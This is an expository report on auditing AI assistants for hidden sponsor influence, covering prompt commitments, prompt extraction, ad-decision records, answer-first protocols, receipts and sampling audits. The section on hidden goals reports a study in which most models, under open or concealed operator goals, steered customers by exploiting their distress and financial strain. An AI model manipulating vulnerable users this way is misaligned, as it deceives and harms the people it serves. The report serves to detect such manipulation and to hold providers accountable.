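Providers usually write a system prompt as a template, and software fills in its fields for each conversation. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 has a field for the current date and time. xAI's template for Grok 3, as reproduced in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), has switches that add or remove passages on web search and memory.

A template might have a field for the user's city, two on/off switches and five experiments, each testing two wordings on randomly chosen users. With 200 cities, it could produce 200 × 4 × 32 = 25,600 different prompts in a single day. A date field raises the total to about 9.3 million over a year, not counting any personal memories the software adds. A published list of hashes of complete prompts would therefore be useless to readers.

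The provider can instead commit to the template, each field and the finished text separately. In an invented example, a user in Leeds asks for a good salsa, and the answer record contains commitments to the following:

| Item | Contents | Reason for a separate commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "You are a helpful assistant. Today is {date}. The user is in {city}. {memory} {experiment}" | Anyone can see which answers share a template |
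| Date | 3 March 2027 | An auditor can compare it with the time of the answer |
| City | Leeds | It can stay private |
| Memory | "The user likes spicy food." | It can stay private, unless the auditor suspects promotional content |
| Experiment | "When salsa comes up, mention brand B." | It could affect a small share of users and never appear in the template |
| Assembled text | The complete prompt as the model received it | It exposes anything the software added outside the template |

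The auditor can then check the record in four steps:

1. Find the template's commitment in the public log.
2. Ask the provider for the text and random number behind each commitment, and recompute them all.
3. Insert the date, city, memory and experiment into the template.
4. Compare the result with the assembled text.

The auditor would have found nothing about brand B by reading the template alone. If the provider had left the experiment out of the record and its software had added the sentence after filling the template, step 4 would reveal it, provided the software computes the last commitment immediately before the model reads the text. If the software computed it before adding the sentence, the auditor would find that everything matched.

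An auditor interested only in sponsors could open the template and the experiment and leave the city and memory closed. The auditor could not then carry out steps 3 and 4, because part of the text would be missing. A zero-knowledge proof could still confirm that the provider had filled in the template correctly, without revealing the private fields. This proof should require far less computation than proving a model's whole calculation, since it covers only joining and hashing a few pages of text.

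### Checking that the published prompt is in use

The July incident at xAI showed that a published prompt may differ from the one in use. One way to check is *extraction*, persuading the assistant to reveal its prompt, but the results are often ambiguous. Willison described a user who asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and was refused. When the user asked whether its instructions forbade it to reveal them, Grok replied "Yes".

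Willison later added two other explanations. The app might have failed to display a prompt containing formatting tags, and the text other users had extracted might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy had found through a search. He concluded it was impossible to tell. In another case, Willison could not confirm a leaked OpenAI prompt himself but thought it was probably accurate because an unusual phrase in it had also appeared in earlier leaks.

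Anyone could settle such a case by hashing the leaked text and comparing the result with the published hash, if the provider had not added a random number before hashing. But even a small copying error, or a formatting tag that the app did not display, would make the hashes differ.

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, by Levin and colleagues, presents a statistical test for this purpose that doesn't require the assistant to reveal anything. In a simple version, an auditor runs the same model with the published prompt, asks it and the live assistant the same questions, and checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. If a hidden sentence raised brand B's share of salsa recommendations from 9 to 30 per cent, about 55 answers from each would usually be enough to detect the difference (again at the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power).

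The auditor would first have to think of asking about salsa. Testing 1,000 types of product would produce about 50 false alarms unless the auditor used a much stricter threshold, which would require about 170 answers from each side for every product, or 340,000 in total. That is well over twice the number of conversations in the August audit of ChatGPT's ads. This test is most practical for apps that other companies build on a model available through an API, because the auditor can use the same model. For ChatGPT itself, outsiders cannot be sure which model to compare with.

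Both methods apply only to the prompt in use on the day of the test, so checking a past answer still requires a record. Hardware attestation could make that record more trustworthy if the attested software assembled the prompt itself and signed the commitment to it. An auditor with access to the provider's systems could also compare the public log with the internal history of prompt changes. The auditor could send some questions anonymously, then demand the records for those answers and look for prompts missing from the log.

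### Detecting hidden goals from conversations

Many assistants run on prompts written by someone other than the model's developer. A business that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, writes its own, and customers see only the replies. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) investigated how much an auditor could infer from the conversation alone.

They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and asked 15 models to make each decision 20 times without any commercial goal. They kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option, then instructed the model to get the customer to take the other. In their opening example, an airline customer short of money can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's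 lack of money as a reason.

Each customer mentioned distress, financial strain, ignorance of the subject or having nobody to ask. In matched control messages, the customer stated the opposite. The system prompt had five versions, including one with no goal, one with an open goal and one that told the model to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser. Two language models labeled the 619,600 resulting replies, and two people checked a sample of 300.

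The nine open-weight models pushed the operator's option in 13.9 per cent of replies without a goal, 54.1 per cent with an open goal and 26.2 per cent with a hidden one. Google's Gemini models did so in 86.5 to 91.4 per cent of replies when the goal was open. Twelve of the 15 models used the customer's distress or financial strain to support the operator's goal.

Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies under any version of the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini advised a customer with little money against buying the seat selection that its prompt told it to sell. An auditor who found the instruction in a log could have shown that the prompt contained a commercial instruction, but would have been wrong to assume that it worked.

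Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on replies from open-weight models with open goals. When a reply pushed an option, the best detectors were 79 per cent accurate at classifying whether it exploited the customer's situation given only the reply, and 83 per cent accurate given the customer's message as well. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Language models not trained for the task averaged at most 62 per cent.

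False alarms would be a problem in practice. In a more realistic test, 9.1 per cent of replies both pushed an option and exploited the customer's situation. One of the better detectors found 67 per cent of these, but about a third of the replies it flagged were false alarms.

Hidden goals made it much harder to tell whether the operator had ordered the push. Given one reply from an assistant with a hidden goal and one from an assistant without a goal, the detectors ranked them correctly 61 per cent of the time for open-weight models and 53 per cent for commercial ones. Two human annotators correctly judged 56 and 66 per cent of a small sample of hidden-goal replies. Adding hidden-goal examples to the detectors' training data raised their score for commercial models to 84 per cent, but an auditor would rarely know in advance how an operator had disguised its instruction.

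Hidden goals are hard to detect partly because the models also push options without being instructed to. If one operator in ten had a hidden goal and the averages for the open-weight models applied, only about 17 per cent of pushes would come from those operators' assistants. The experiment also used short, invented exchanges in which the goal always contradicted the model's own preference. A sponsor's influence might be even harder to detect if the model already tended to favour its product.

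### Full publication or hashes only

The usual argument for keeping prompts secret is security. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports warnings that attackers could study published prompts for weaknesses. Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University and the software company Pegasystems, replied in the article that publication mattered more than the risks. A business might also consider its prompt a trade secret, particularly if its product is mostly a well-written prompt on top of somebody else's model.

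These are reasonable grounds for withholding some passages, such as instructions for spotting fraud, but much weaker grounds for withholding commercial instructions. Attackers gain little from learning that an assistant is told to mention a certain airline, while customers have an obvious reason to want to know.

Publishing the full text of a system prompt lets people read it without permission. Willison searched every Claude prompt on record and found that Fable 5.1's was the first with links to websites outside Anthropic, all three of them about drug safety. Anyone could search for brand names in the same way. He also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna summarize the changes, because he did not trust Claude to summarize its own prompt. According to Luna's summary, Anthropic had dropped explicit rules against inviting users to continue a conversation. Readers interested in how companies keep users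 engaged might want to ask why. A hash alone would have shown them only that the prompt had changed.

A log of commitments is useful even when the text is public, because the provider could otherwise edit an old prompt on its website. Anthropic dates each version of the Opus 5 prompt but does not print a hash beside it. A hash on the same page would add little, since Anthropic could change the prompt and the hash together.

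The two approaches can also be combined. A provider could commit to each paragraph of its prompt separately, publish most of them and replace those it considers sensitive with their commitments. Readers would see where text was missing, and an auditor could check that none of the hidden paragraphs was commercial. The provider might also promise to release the hidden paragraphs after a fixed period, as Apple promises to release its server software within 90 days.

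For operators' prompts, Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look a goal up instead of inferring it from the wording of replies. Some businesses would probably fail to register, but a model's provider receives the operator's prompt with every API request. The provider could commit to that prompt automatically, without trusting the business to declare its contents.

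## Recording how an ad was chosen

A record of the system prompt covers the instructions that reached the model, but a separate system uses the conversation to choose ChatGPT's ads. An auditor needs an *ad-decision record*, a log entry for each choice, to find out what information the ads system had and when. Together with the answer record, it could help establish whether anything passed from the ads system to the model.

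### How ChatGPT picks an ad

OpenAI shows ads to adults on its Free and Go plans, except in Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory. According to OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers, an ad can run only if it has passed review and its campaign has not ended or used up its budget. An unverified account or a payment problem can also stop it from running.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* summarizes an October 2026 post by two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, on how ChatGPT ads are chosen. A language model called the *orchestrator* reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries based on what the user might want to buy. The ads system uses these queries to retrieve candidate ads, filters and scores them, and enters the best ones in an auction. If a user asks about a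 trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand, the query might be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", even though the user never connected the two. The system may also return no ad, which the engineers consider a normal outcome.

The user's settings determine what information the ads system may use. It can always use the current conversation and basic details such as general location and language. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) adds device type to this list and reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before it personalizes their ads. With personalization on, the system may also use past chats, memories, reactions to earlier ads and "personalized model responses" in the current chat, according to OpenAI. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that advertisers can also target specific people by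 email address or phone number.

ChatGPT's replies are used in choosing ads, which could explain why an ad might promote the same brand as the answer above it. If the ad-decision record shows that the orchestrator read the reply and then wrote a query naming the brand, the answer probably led to the ad. If the orchestrator named the brand before ChatGPT wrote the reply, and the user had not mentioned it, the auditor would have reason to look further. OpenAI does not document whether the orchestrator reads the answer directly above the ad or only earlier ones.

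OpenAI's guide for advertisers describes the last step as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". OpenAI has not published the formula. In the usual version, each ad's score is its relevance multiplied by its bid, and the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won:

price = (runner-up's relevance × runner-up's bid) / winner's relevance

Suppose brand A bids $4 per click and has a relevance of 0.5, while brand B bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.8. Brand B wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays 2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50 per click.

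The real calculation is probably more complicated, because some advertisers pay for views and others for clicks. To compare their bids, the system presumably estimates how likely the user is to click. If that chance is 1 per cent, a bid of $4 per click is worth $40 per thousand views. An auditor would need these estimates as well as the bids to work out why an ad won.

OpenAI's accounts differ on how money affects the choice of ad. The launch post says that OpenAI first shows the advertiser most relevant to the chat and does not mention bids, while the help page mentions both relevance and bids. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, the orchestrator first checks whether an ad has value for the user and only then considers its value to the advertiser. These accounts may describe different stages of the same process, but an auditor would need the scores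 to confirm this.

### What the record should contain

OpenAI's servers probably hold much of this information already. Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads* describes traffic that a researcher captured from phones whose owners had agreed to take part. Each ad arrived with a request number, the advertiser's account number and four encrypted tokens. Anyone can read the tokens' creation times without the key.

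The table shows a possible ad-decision record and separates what OpenAI has documented about ChatGPT from what outsiders have observed or can only infer.

| Field | What to record | What is known about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the selection, and when the ad appeared | Observed in part, through the tokens' creation times |
| Conversation reference | Random identifier shared with the answer record | Request number observed; link to the answer inferred |
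| Signals read | Consent settings, messages, replies, memories, location and audience lists | Types of signal documented |
| Queries | Exact text that the orchestrator wrote | Documented |
| Eligible ads | Candidates retrieved, and the reason for each exclusion | Retrieval and filtering documented; stored reasons inferred |
| Scores | Relevance, value to the user, and estimated chance of a click or purchase | Relevance and user value documented; estimates inferred |
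| Bids | Maximum bid, billing type and remaining budget | Documented |
| Winner | Ad or ads chosen, or the reason for showing none | Documented |
| Price | Amount charged, with the runner-up's score | Second-price rule documented; formula inferred |
| Software version | Hashes of the orchestrator, scoring models and settings, plus any test group | Frequent changes documented; hashes and test groups inferred |
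| Policy version | Written rules and the models that enforce them | Both documented |

For some decisions, the log needs to record more than one winner and price. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports a test in which several advertisers share one placement. An advertiser who pays per click owes nothing until the user clicks, so the provider would have to log the final charge in a second entry that refers to the first.

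The software version matters because OpenAI is still changing the system. OpenAI warns advertisers that improvements to its delivery systems and models can make their results fluctuate. Digiday's *A closer look at OpenAI's ads manager* reported that OpenAI was updating its tool for advertisers every day and giving different advertisers different versions. If OpenAI tests its auction the same way, it could choose two ads in the same minute under different rules.

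The amount of data seems manageable. Datta told AdExchanger that ChatGPT receives millions of requests per minute. A 4-kilobyte record would have room for 100 candidate ads at 40 bytes each. With one such record per decision, two million decisions a minute would fill about 11.5 terabytes a day. The provider could store the text of the ads and policies once and refer to it by hash.

Records for other assistants might have to cover more systems. Qiu and Mei found that Google and Microsoft fill the ad space around AI answers from existing campaigns, which also supply ads for the companies' other products.

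### Rules that changed during the year

To judge whether an ad was allowed, an auditor needs the rules that were in force when it appeared. OpenAI published eight versions of its ad rules between March and November 2026, according to the change list in its *Ad policies* (2026).

In its launch post of February 2026, OpenAI promised that ads were "not eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics", such as health. In April, version 1.1 ended the automatic ban on ads in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice, but still barred them from sensitive conversations. OpenAI updated the launch post on 11 August but left the original promise in place, as Search Engine Journal pointed out.

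An ad for a budgeting app shown below a request for advice on paying off a mortgage would have broken the placement rules in March but might have complied in May. An auditor who relied on the launch post would object to the ad in either month.

Outside tests have the same problem. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, found ads on 28.69 per cent of its commercial healthcare questions in July 2026. Search Engine Journal explains that this does not show OpenAI broke its rules, because a question about buying a health product may not involve anyone's personal health. To decide a particular case, an auditor would need the conversation and the rules that applied to it.

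OpenAI's list of changes gives only the month of each version, and versions 1.4 and 1.5 both date from August. Ads for legal services were still banned after the update of 10 August, but version 1.5 allowed them in the United States later that month. An auditor who found a law firm's ad from mid-August could not tell from the list whether it was permitted. The list also summarizes each change without reproducing the old text.

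In September, version 1.6 clarified that OpenAI can decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. The log should therefore record why each ad was excluded, since OpenAI could reject an ad to protect the user or to hold back a competitor.

The policy version should include a hash of both the policy text and the models that apply it. Datta told AdExchanger that OpenAI turns its written policies into machine-learning models because it cannot apply them by hand at this scale. One such model has to distinguish users discussing their own mental health, where ads are banned, from users learning about mental illness in general, where an ad may be acceptable. Retraining that model could change which conversations receive ads even if the policy text stayed the same.

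### Committing to the answer before choosing the ad

A provider could offer evidence that an ad did not affect an answer by finishing the answer first. An *answer-first protocol* might work as follows:

1. The chat system finishes the answer and creates an answer record with a new random identifier.
2. The log accepts the record and returns a receipt.
3. Only then does the chat system send the conversation and the identifier to the ads system.
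4. The ads system picks an ad and creates an ad-decision record that contains the identifier and the hash of the answer record.
5. The app displays the ad, and the next signed tree head covers both records.

If an ad-decision record contains the answer record's hash, an auditor can tell that it was created after the answer record without trusting the provider's clock. Nobody could have known the hash before the answer record existed.

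Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the ads system currently chooses an ad while ChatGPT is still writing. Buchodi likewise observed ads arriving in the same stream of data as the answer. Under this design, OpenAI would have to delay the choice until the answer was complete. Since the ads appear below the answer, many users would still be reading and might not notice the delay.

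The protocol proves the order of the two records, which may not be the order of the decisions. A dishonest provider could run the auction early, give the winner's name to the model, wait for the answer record and then write the ad-decision record. It could also give the model a standing list of advertisers, and then the outcome of a particular auction would not matter.

### Cases the order of records does not cover

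ChatGPT displays its answers as it writes them, so a provider might want to choose an ad before the answer is finished. The provider could commit to each part of the answer as it appears and have the ad-decision record refer to the latest part. If it chose the ad after 150 words of a 400-word answer, the records would show that those 150 words came before the choice, but the ad could still have influenced the other 250.

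A conversation with several turns causes a similar problem. An ad that the provider chose after the first answer already exists when the model writes the second. Even if both turns follow the protocol, the auditor still has to check that the ad was not in the second answer's context. The user might also have typed the advertiser's name after seeing the ad, which would put the name in the context without any action by the provider.

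The protocol cannot work for ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is finished, because the provider has to choose the ad before the answer exists. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced this visual format in October. The provider could instead commit to the complete input, the model version and the random seed before choosing the ad. If the software gives repeatable results, an auditor could later rerun the model with these inputs to check whether it produces the same image.

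Training the model that writes answers on the results of ads is harder to detect. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says that data on what people do after clicking an ad, such as making a purchase, help OpenAI show more relevant ads. According to OpenAI, most campaigns used bids based on clicks or such outcomes by August 2026. OpenAI describes these data as an input to its ads system, not to the training of the model that writes answers. If a provider used them as a reward signal for that model, every answer could be commercially influenced before its ad auction began, and the answer-first records would not reveal it.

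### Logs of what each system could read

An answer's independence from ads depends on whether information could pass from the ads system to the model, but timestamps show only when events happened. If the servers that write answers cannot read ad data, the auction can run before, during or after the answer without affecting its independence.

An *access log* records which program read which data, and when. Storage systems can create these entries automatically and also record requests they refused. The provider should log every change to the programs' permissions, because permissions determine what a program could have read. In ChatGPT's case, the ads system would have permission to read the conversation, and the chat system would have access to ad data only when a user shared an ad through "Ask ChatGPT".

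Permissions change much less often than ChatGPT answers questions, so an auditor might assess billions of answers by reading a few hundred permission changes a year. If no rule gave the chat system access to ad data between March and June, that is evidence that it didn't use ad data in any answer from those months, including later turns and generated images. The auditor could also check whether any program that prepared training data had read records of clicks or purchases.

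Ad data could still reach the model by a permitted route. The model and the ads system can both use the user's memories, so if the ads system could also write to memory, it could leave a brand name there for the model to read. The log therefore has to cover writes as well as reads. Product feeds are another possible route. Advertisers can supply them to OpenAI, and if ChatGPT also used them for shopping answers, the access would look routine even though the content was commercial. An employee could also copy ad data into a file with a harmless name.

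An append-only log would reveal later changes to these entries, but the provider could still falsify them from the start. That would mean interfering with systems that the provider's security staff also rely on to detect intruders, so more people would be likely to notice.

### What auditors of other ad systems have learned

Advertisers have long had a similar problem, because the companies that sell ads also run the auctions and count the views. In *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case about Google's search engine, the court found in 2024 that Google had raised the prices of text ads by adjusting its auctions. One method, called "squashing", raised the runner-up's score so that the winner had to pay more.

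In the earlier auction, if the provider raises brand A's relevance from 0.5 to 0.55, brand A's score rises from 2.0 to 2.2. Brand B still wins, but now pays $2.75 per click instead of $2.50. Neither bid has changed, and the user sees the same ad.

Jerry Dischler, a senior Google advertising executive, testified that the company tended not to tell advertisers about pricing changes. The evidence came from internal documents and sworn testimony after years of litigation. The judge criticized Google for failing to preserve employees' chat messages. A log of scores and software versions would have let an auditor date the changes much sooner, though someone would still have had to check whether the new scores were justified.

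Routine audits already exist for ad measurement. The Media Rating Council, a US industry body founded in the 1960s, accredits companies that measure audiences and ads after independent accountants have audited them. Under its standards, a display ad generally counts as viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one second. These audits show that companies can regularly open confidential ad systems to outside auditors without a lawsuit. But accreditation traditionally covers whether a company counted its ads correctly, not why it chose them. Public ad archives don't show why either, since they list the ads that ran but not the ones they were chosen over.

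Computer scientists have proposed auctions that outsiders can verify. *Practical Secrecy-Preserving, Verifiably Correct and Trustworthy Auctions* (2006), by Parkes, Rabin, Shieber and Thorpe, describes an auction in which bidders submit encrypted bids. After the auction closes, the auctioneer decrypts the bids, determines the result and publishes a proof that it is correct, without revealing the bids. *Verifiable Auctions for Online Ad Exchanges* (2013), by Angel and Walfish, adapts the idea to online advertising, where an auction has to finish in a fraction of a second.

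### Keeping bids secret from the public

Advertisers have good reasons to hide their bids from competitors, so a provider could publish commitments to the bids instead of the bids themselves. Each bid would need its own secret random number, because otherwise a competitor could work out the bid by trying every likely amount. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, a range with only 201 amounts in whole cents.

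Each advertiser could then check its own bid against the published commitment. An auditor bound by confidentiality could open all the bids in a sample of auctions and recompute the scores and prices. The public could receive a zero-knowledge proof that the ad with the highest score won and that the price followed the rule. For an auction with a few dozen candidates, the proof would cover only simple arithmetic once the relevance scores are known, and it would not show that those scores were fair.

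The proof also could not show that every bid was real. In the example, the provider could invent a third brand with a relevance of 0.8 and a bid of $2.90. Brand B would still win, by 2.4 to 2.32, but would pay $2.90 instead of $2.50, and the proof would confirm the arithmetic. To find the invented brand, the auditor would have to compare the bids with OpenAI's advertiser accounts, campaign settings and invoices.

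## Showing that no commercial input was present

A sponsor's instruction in the record of an answer shows that a commercial input was present, but an auditor who finds no such instruction can't rule one out, because the provider wrote the record and could have omitted it. To establish that no commercial input reached the model through its context, the auditor needs a complete record of that context, evidence that the model ran on it and on nothing else, and assurance that the provider left no answers out of the log. *Completeness* means that the log covers every answer and all of its inputs.

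### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the problem using an invented firm. The firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. One email shown to have lacked approval contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor must know that the records cover every email and that each email was approved. If the evidence allows neither conclusion, the auditor gives the verdict "undecidable" and names the missing record.

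Zhao also proves that a log kept only by the party under audit can never support such a claim. The proof also applies to AI assistants. Suppose an assistant gave a million answers in March, all without sponsored text in the context. If it had given one more answer with sponsored text, and the provider had left that answer out, the log would be identical. Any rule for reading the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and witnesses don't change this result, because they cover only the entries that the provider submitted.

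A small experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, is consistent with the proof. The software running an AI agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity, and the researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The auditor therefore needs records that the provider does not write. In Zhao's example, the firm's mail gateway recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. Zhao leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have sent it from the same account. An AI assistant has no equivalent of the mail gateway, because the provider assembles the context on its own servers and no outsider sees all of it. An auditor has to combine partial records from users, advertisers and suppliers.

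The claim also has to be precise enough to check. Zhao requires it to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Ads do not influence answers" does not meet these requirements. A provider could instead claim that between 1 and 31 March, no context for an answer to a US user on its free plan contained ad text or a sponsor's instruction, unless the user had chosen to share an ad. The provider would also name the records and the decision rule. This claim is much easier to audit, but it is narrower than the first and does not cover training.

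Records can have gaps for reasons other than fraud. Ojewale and colleagues point out that many organizations scatter deployment details across configuration files, experiment-tracking tools and email threads. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, without treating it as proof that the missing event broke the rules.

### Receipts and sequence numbers

The user is the only outsider who sees every answer in a conversation, so the provider could send a signed receipt with each one, promising to log its record. The receipt might contain the time, a sequence number, the hash of the answer record and a deadline for logging it. The user's app can check the signature immediately. If the provider also sends the random number used in the commitment to the output, the app can check that the record matches the text on the screen. After the deadline, the app asks for an inclusion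 proof. If the provider cannot supply one, the user has the signed receipt as evidence that the provider broke its promise.

Without a receipt, an inclusion proof helps only someone who already knows which entry to ask for. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* starts from the concern that an operator might benefit from omitting entries from its log. An outside reader of the log would not know which entries to look for.

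Only a few users need to check their receipts. Suppose a provider issues receipts but drops 10,000 of the promised records, and one user in 1,000 checks. The chance that nobody notices is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes the provider cannot predict who will check. A provider that knew which users never check could drop only their records, so it would be better for an independent party's software to check automatically.

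The provider should issue the receipt only after safely storing the record, or a crash could erase a record that already has a receipt. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this step in a system that logs AI policy decisions, measuring the path from acknowledging one decision to recovering its record. The prototype has no public witnesses or gossip. A receipt from such a system could show that one decision was stored, but not that all of them were.

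A user can check the question, answer and time that a receipt covers, but not the rest of the context. If the provider added a sponsor's sentence to the context and left it out of the record, the receipt would still match what the user knows.

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing records if the provider assigns each number when the question arrives and prints it on the user's receipt. An entry's position in the log can't serve as this number, because an answer that never enters the log leaves no gap. If users hold receipts 5119 and 5121, the auditor can ask for record 5120. If the provider tries to hide an answer by reusing a number, two users will hold different receipts numbered 5120, and at least one of them will fail to find a matching record. The provider could still answer a question without issuing a number or receipt, which only that user or their app could notice.

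The provider can number the answers within each conversation, so a user who received five answers should have receipts 1 to 5. If each receipt includes the hash of the one before, the last receipt alone commits the provider to the whole series. A single counter for the whole service would have to be shared by thousands of servers, and it would reveal how many questions the service receives, which the provider may want to keep secret.

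Receipts can also cover inputs. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an AI agent signs exactly one receipt for each tool call. Comparing the receipts with the agent's account reveals any calls that the agent made up or left out. This guards against an unreliable model but not against a dishonest provider, which controls the software that signs the receipts. If the tool's operator signed them instead, an auditor could compare them with the tool results in the answer record to look for a response that the provider had removed.

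### Comparing the log with invoices and computing use

*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. The auditor should sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can pick shipping documents and check whether each has a matching recorded sale.

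An advertiser's invoice can serve the same purpose. The auditor picks a charge from the invoice, finds the ad-decision record for it, and follows the identifier in that record to the answer. If there is no such record, the provider has charged for something it did not log. The auditor should also work from the log to the invoices to find recorded ads that nobody paid for. Zhao recommends such two-way comparisons because the first direction tests whether the log is complete and the second tests whether the recorded events took place.

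The auditor should also look for income without matching ad decisions. Suppose that advertisers' invoices for March total $10.4 million but the charges in the ad-decision records total $10 million. The $400,000 difference might be tax or late corrections, or it might be a flat fee for a standing instruction in the system prompt, which would never create an ad-decision record. Qiu and Mei suggest that sponsors might use retainers to buy influence over how answers frame a subject, because there is no single ad to bill for. In one of their examples, a dominant treadmill manufacturer pays for fitness advice that recommends buying a good treadmill without naming a brand. The auditor should get the invoices and contracts from the advertisers, since the provider could alter its own copies.

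Invoices do not reveal self-preferencing, because the provider does not bill itself for favoring its own shop. They also do not show affiliate links that a tool's operator adds without the provider's knowledge, since the commission goes to the operator.

An auditor can roughly check how many answers the provider gave from its computing use. If the logged answers should have taken 9.6 million processor-hours and the processors ran for 10 million, the auditor can ask what the other 4 per cent was used for. Internal tests and failed requests might explain the difference, but it could also include some unlogged answers. This comparison would probably not reveal a gap of one answer in a thousand. It would also not reveal an input left out of the log, since a sponsor's sentence of 30 tokens adds only 1 per cent to a context of 3,000. If the provider rents its processors, the owner's bills are better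 evidence than the provider's own meters.

Websites and tool operators also have relevant records, because their servers log incoming requests. If a travel site's log shows a request from the assistant at 14:02 but no answer record mentions the site, the auditor has reason to investigate what happened to the response. The assistant may have discarded it or stored it for later.

### Checking a random sample

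No auditor can open a billion records, but a random sample can reveal whether a meaningful share of them is false. As in Guo and colleagues' audits, the chance of catching at least one false record rises with the number of checks. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the auditor makes *n* random checks, it is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the auditor checks 3,000 at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The size of the log hardly matters. To reach 95 per cent, an auditor needs 299 checks if 1 per cent of the records are false, about 30,000 if 0.01 per cent are, and about three million if one in a million is.

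An auditor who checks a sample of 3,000 records and finds nothing wrong can say with about 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the records in the log are false. A log of a billion records could still contain hundreds of thousands of false ones. The sample also contains almost no information about any particular disputed answer, so the auditor should check the record of that answer directly.

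The formula assumes that the provider fixed the records before anyone drew the sample. Otherwise, the provider could wait for the auditor's list and correct only those 3,000 records. The auditor should therefore draw the sample only after witnesses have countersigned a tree head. The draw should depend on a number that neither side could predict or choose, such as the next day's lottery result. A provider that could predict the draw might keep accurate records only at the positions it expected the auditor to check.

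It also assumes that each check is reliable. If a check detects a false record only half the time, the chance of finding one in the example falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Some checks cannot work at all. The PCAOB gives the example of asking customers to confirm the debts a company has recorded, which will not reveal any it left out. Comparing a false answer record with another internal log that the same software wrote could be just as useless.

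Unreliable checks can also flag an honest provider. To allow for this, Guo and colleagues reject a provider only if at least four of a day's 3,000 random audits raise an alarm. If audits of a dishonest provider raise one alarm per 1,000, they catch it on a given day at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if a single alarm were enough. They repeat the audits over a month to make up for the lower daily detection rate.

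Every record must have a chance of being sampled, but a record that the provider never created has none. The auditor can instead sample users' receipts and look up the matching records. But people who volunteer their receipts may differ from other users, so the 95 per cent figure would not apply to the whole service. The auditor could also ask the assistant questions from ordinary-looking accounts and check whether each answer was logged, though this fails if the provider recognizes the accounts.

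A provider may be unable to open a commitment because it has lost the data. The PCAOB tells auditors who cannot examine an item to consider whether their conclusion would change if the item were wrong. Here one false record would change the conclusion, so a provider that fails to open just one of the 3,000 commitments should not get a clean result until the auditor finds other evidence about that answer.

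An auditor can save a lot of work by sampling where false records are most likely. Suppose that shopping questions make up 2 per cent of the log and that all the false records are among them. If 0.1 per cent of the whole log is false, then 5 per cent of the shopping records are false, and checking 59 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The auditor has to sort the records by subject, because a provider could file its sponsored answers under another subject.

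### A disputed mattress recommendation

In an invented example, a user tells an assistant about back pain and asks for a mattress under $1,000. The assistant recommends brand B. Three months later, the user learns that brand B advertises with the provider and files a complaint. The user has kept the receipt, so the auditor can find the answer record, and the provider opens its commitments. Four different things might have happened:

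- The system prompt told the model to recommend brand B to anyone shopping for a mattress, and the provider logged this truthfully.
- The search software put a favorable review of brand B into the context because brand B had paid for a higher ranking. The log labels the review as an ordinary web page.
- The software added brand B's ad text to the context just before the model ran, but left it out of the record.
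- The context contained nothing commercial, but the provider had trained the model to favor advertisers.

The table shows what the auditor would see with three levels of evidence. The provider can edit its ordinary internal logs at any time. In a witnessed log, independent witnesses countersign a tree head covering the record soon after the assistant answers.

| What happened | Ordinary internal logs | Witnessed log | Witnessed log plus attestation or rerunning |
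|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor instruction, truthfully logged | The instruction, unless the provider has since deleted it | The instruction, which the provider could not delete unnoticed | The instruction, with evidence that the model read it |
| Paid review, logged as an ordinary source | A review with no sign of payment | The same review and the same false label, unchanged since the answer | Evidence that the model read the review, but usually no sign of payment |
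| Ad text, left out of the record | A clean context | A clean context with valid proofs | A mismatch if attestation covers the final text; possibly a poor fit between context and answer in a rerun |
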